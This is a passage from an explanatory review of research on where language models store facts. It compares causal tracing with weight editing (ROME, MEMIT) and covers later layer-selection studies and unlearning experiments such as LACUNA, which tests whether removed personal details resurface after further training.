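Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which representations carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit can override information from other layers, as in the layer 12 example above, and hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

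This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. But Hase and colleagues point out that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, contrary to the evidence Meng and colleagues cited, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

The two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because Meng and colleagues averaged over facts while Hase and colleagues compared one fact with another. Suppose ROME always works best at layer 6, while traces peak anywhere from layer 2 to layer 10, centred on layer 6. The average trace would then peak at the best layer for editing, but the trace of an individual fact would add no useful information. Averages may therefore be useful for choosing a general region, and Hase and colleagues agree that tracing helped to identify the last subject token as a good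 place to edit.

Their result also does not show that edits work equally well wherever a model stores a fact, because the peak of a trace may not be the storage site. Tracing may be too unstable to assign a fact to one layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that, depending on the wording, the traced layer was 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location and 14 or 18 for the Space Needle's. These are only two facts, but if such shifts are common, traces of single prompts would predict the best layer to edit badly even if each fact had a fixed location.

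#### Edits at random locations

Under the override hypothesis, a successful edit is weaker evidence that the edited site stores the fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how strong the evidence from editing internal representations can be. They adapted methods for aligning language models to find the best possible edit at each chosen location. In one case they report, the evidence for a location looked strong, yet the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model.

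An edit is evidence that the proposed site stores the fact only if it works better there than at other sites of the same size, with equal effort to find the best edit at each. Meng and colleagues met part of this standard by comparing layers and positions. Dai and colleagues used a weaker control, random neurons.

### Later evidence on choosing where to edit

Work since 2023 has mostly supported the practical conclusion of Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up research that found the same weak relationship in more models and test settings. It proposes choosing layers using gradients for both the old and new answers, so that the choice accounts for the edit as well as the original recall.

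Park and Jo moved a window of four edited layers through two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared MEMIT's success with the average tracing effect in the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the same pattern.

The result in Dream is unlikely to be due to a faulty trace. Multiplying MLP outputs by their gradients, and setting those outputs to zero, both ranked the layers almost exactly as tracing did, with correlations of 0.98. All three methods measure what recall depends on, and their rankings did not match the editing results. Park and Jo chose their layers by trying edits directly. Tracing was a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer, since edits in both models worked best at the last token of the subject.

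Editing at the right location did not guarantee a successful edit, either. When answers had several tokens, edits failed much more often in these models, which fill in a masked answer step by step, than in comparable models that write from left to right. MEMIT had optimised the edit only for a prompt in which the whole answer was masked, but the models also process partly completed answers. Including those in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance without changing the edit's location.

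There is some evidence in favour of using traces. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing which layers to edit in Google's Gemma 3:

| Layers edited | New answer given | Rephrased questions | Unrelated answers kept | Fine-grained generalisation | Fine-grained preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77 | 93.09 | 96.43 | 70.90 | 19.83 |
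| Chosen by tracing | 95.22 | 93.33 | 96.78 | 75.01 | 17.43 |
| Chosen separately for each input | 96.00 | 91.09 | 95.90 | 76.25 | 19.66 |

Editing the layers chosen by tracing worked better than editing the last three layers on four of the five measures, but three of those gains were below half a point. The last three layers are a weak baseline, since many studies have found that edits work better in earlier layers. A fixed set of early-to-middle layers, like the one that beat tracing in GPT-J, would be a harder test. Choosing layers separately for each input gave the best results on two measures and the worst on two others.

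Tracing may be more useful for distinguishing types of knowledge than for locating individual facts. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), traces of formulas and verbal descriptions of rules peaked in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, while traces of particular instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The paper's method therefore edits two groups of layers. Comparing it with the same pair of edits at other depths would show whether any improvement depends on editing the traced layers.

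### Erasing information from known weights

Location could matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove information from a model. An edit that overrides a fact in a later layer may leave the original record in place, so a new prompt or further training could recover the fact.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes this argument for MLP layers that look up facts. Tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so they can select components that extract an answer as well as those that first add it to the residual stream. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the answer remains in the stream and an attacker may find another way to extract it. The paper therefore compares these methods with identifying the fact-lookup layers by hand, partly by using probes to find where a model's activations reveal an athlete's sport. The paper hypothesizes that edits to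 the lookup layers are harder to circumvent.

A direct test requires a model whose storage sites are already known. If researchers treated the neurons selected by one attribution method as the correct answer, they would only measure how well other methods agree with it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing which weights would store the information before training the model on it.

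Researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented personal details about 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. The models' general abilities stayed about the same, and both memorised enough details for an unlearning test.

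Boglioni and colleagues then used several methods to try to remove details about people in three of the groups while keeping details about the others. They scored each weight by how the method had changed it, and calculated the probability that a random weight assigned to those three groups scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A probability of 0.5 means that the method did not distinguish between the two sets of weights, and 1 means that it distinguished them perfectly.

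For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored highest among the existing methods, at 0.515. It trains the model against the unwanted answers without first locating them. SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change and scored 0.915. A model can thus stop producing information even when the unlearning method has barely targeted the weights that store it. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT and edits early-to-middle MLP layers, removed the least. More aggressive settings also made the model lose details it was supposed to keep.

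The difference between suppressing and erasing became clearer after further training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details about other people, then prompted them 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the test had their details exposed at least once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose parts of the model, left many people exposed. SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle the fewest. The oracle used a simpler training objective than SimNPO, so a better objective is unlikely to explain its success. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did.

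These results are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues, because knowing the true location can help even if tracing fails to find it. Boglioni and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that successful unlearning does not depend on changing the parameters that current localisation methods select. They also cite Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), who found that attribution methods tend to select the same neurons for different memorised texts.

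The artificial storage sites limit how far the result applies to ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's details over random individual weights, whereas tracing is used to find layers and knowledge attribution is used to find neurons. Ordinary training may also spread a fact over far more of the network, leaving no small set of weights for an oracle to change. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that developers who train on sensitive information confine it to chosen parameters from the start.
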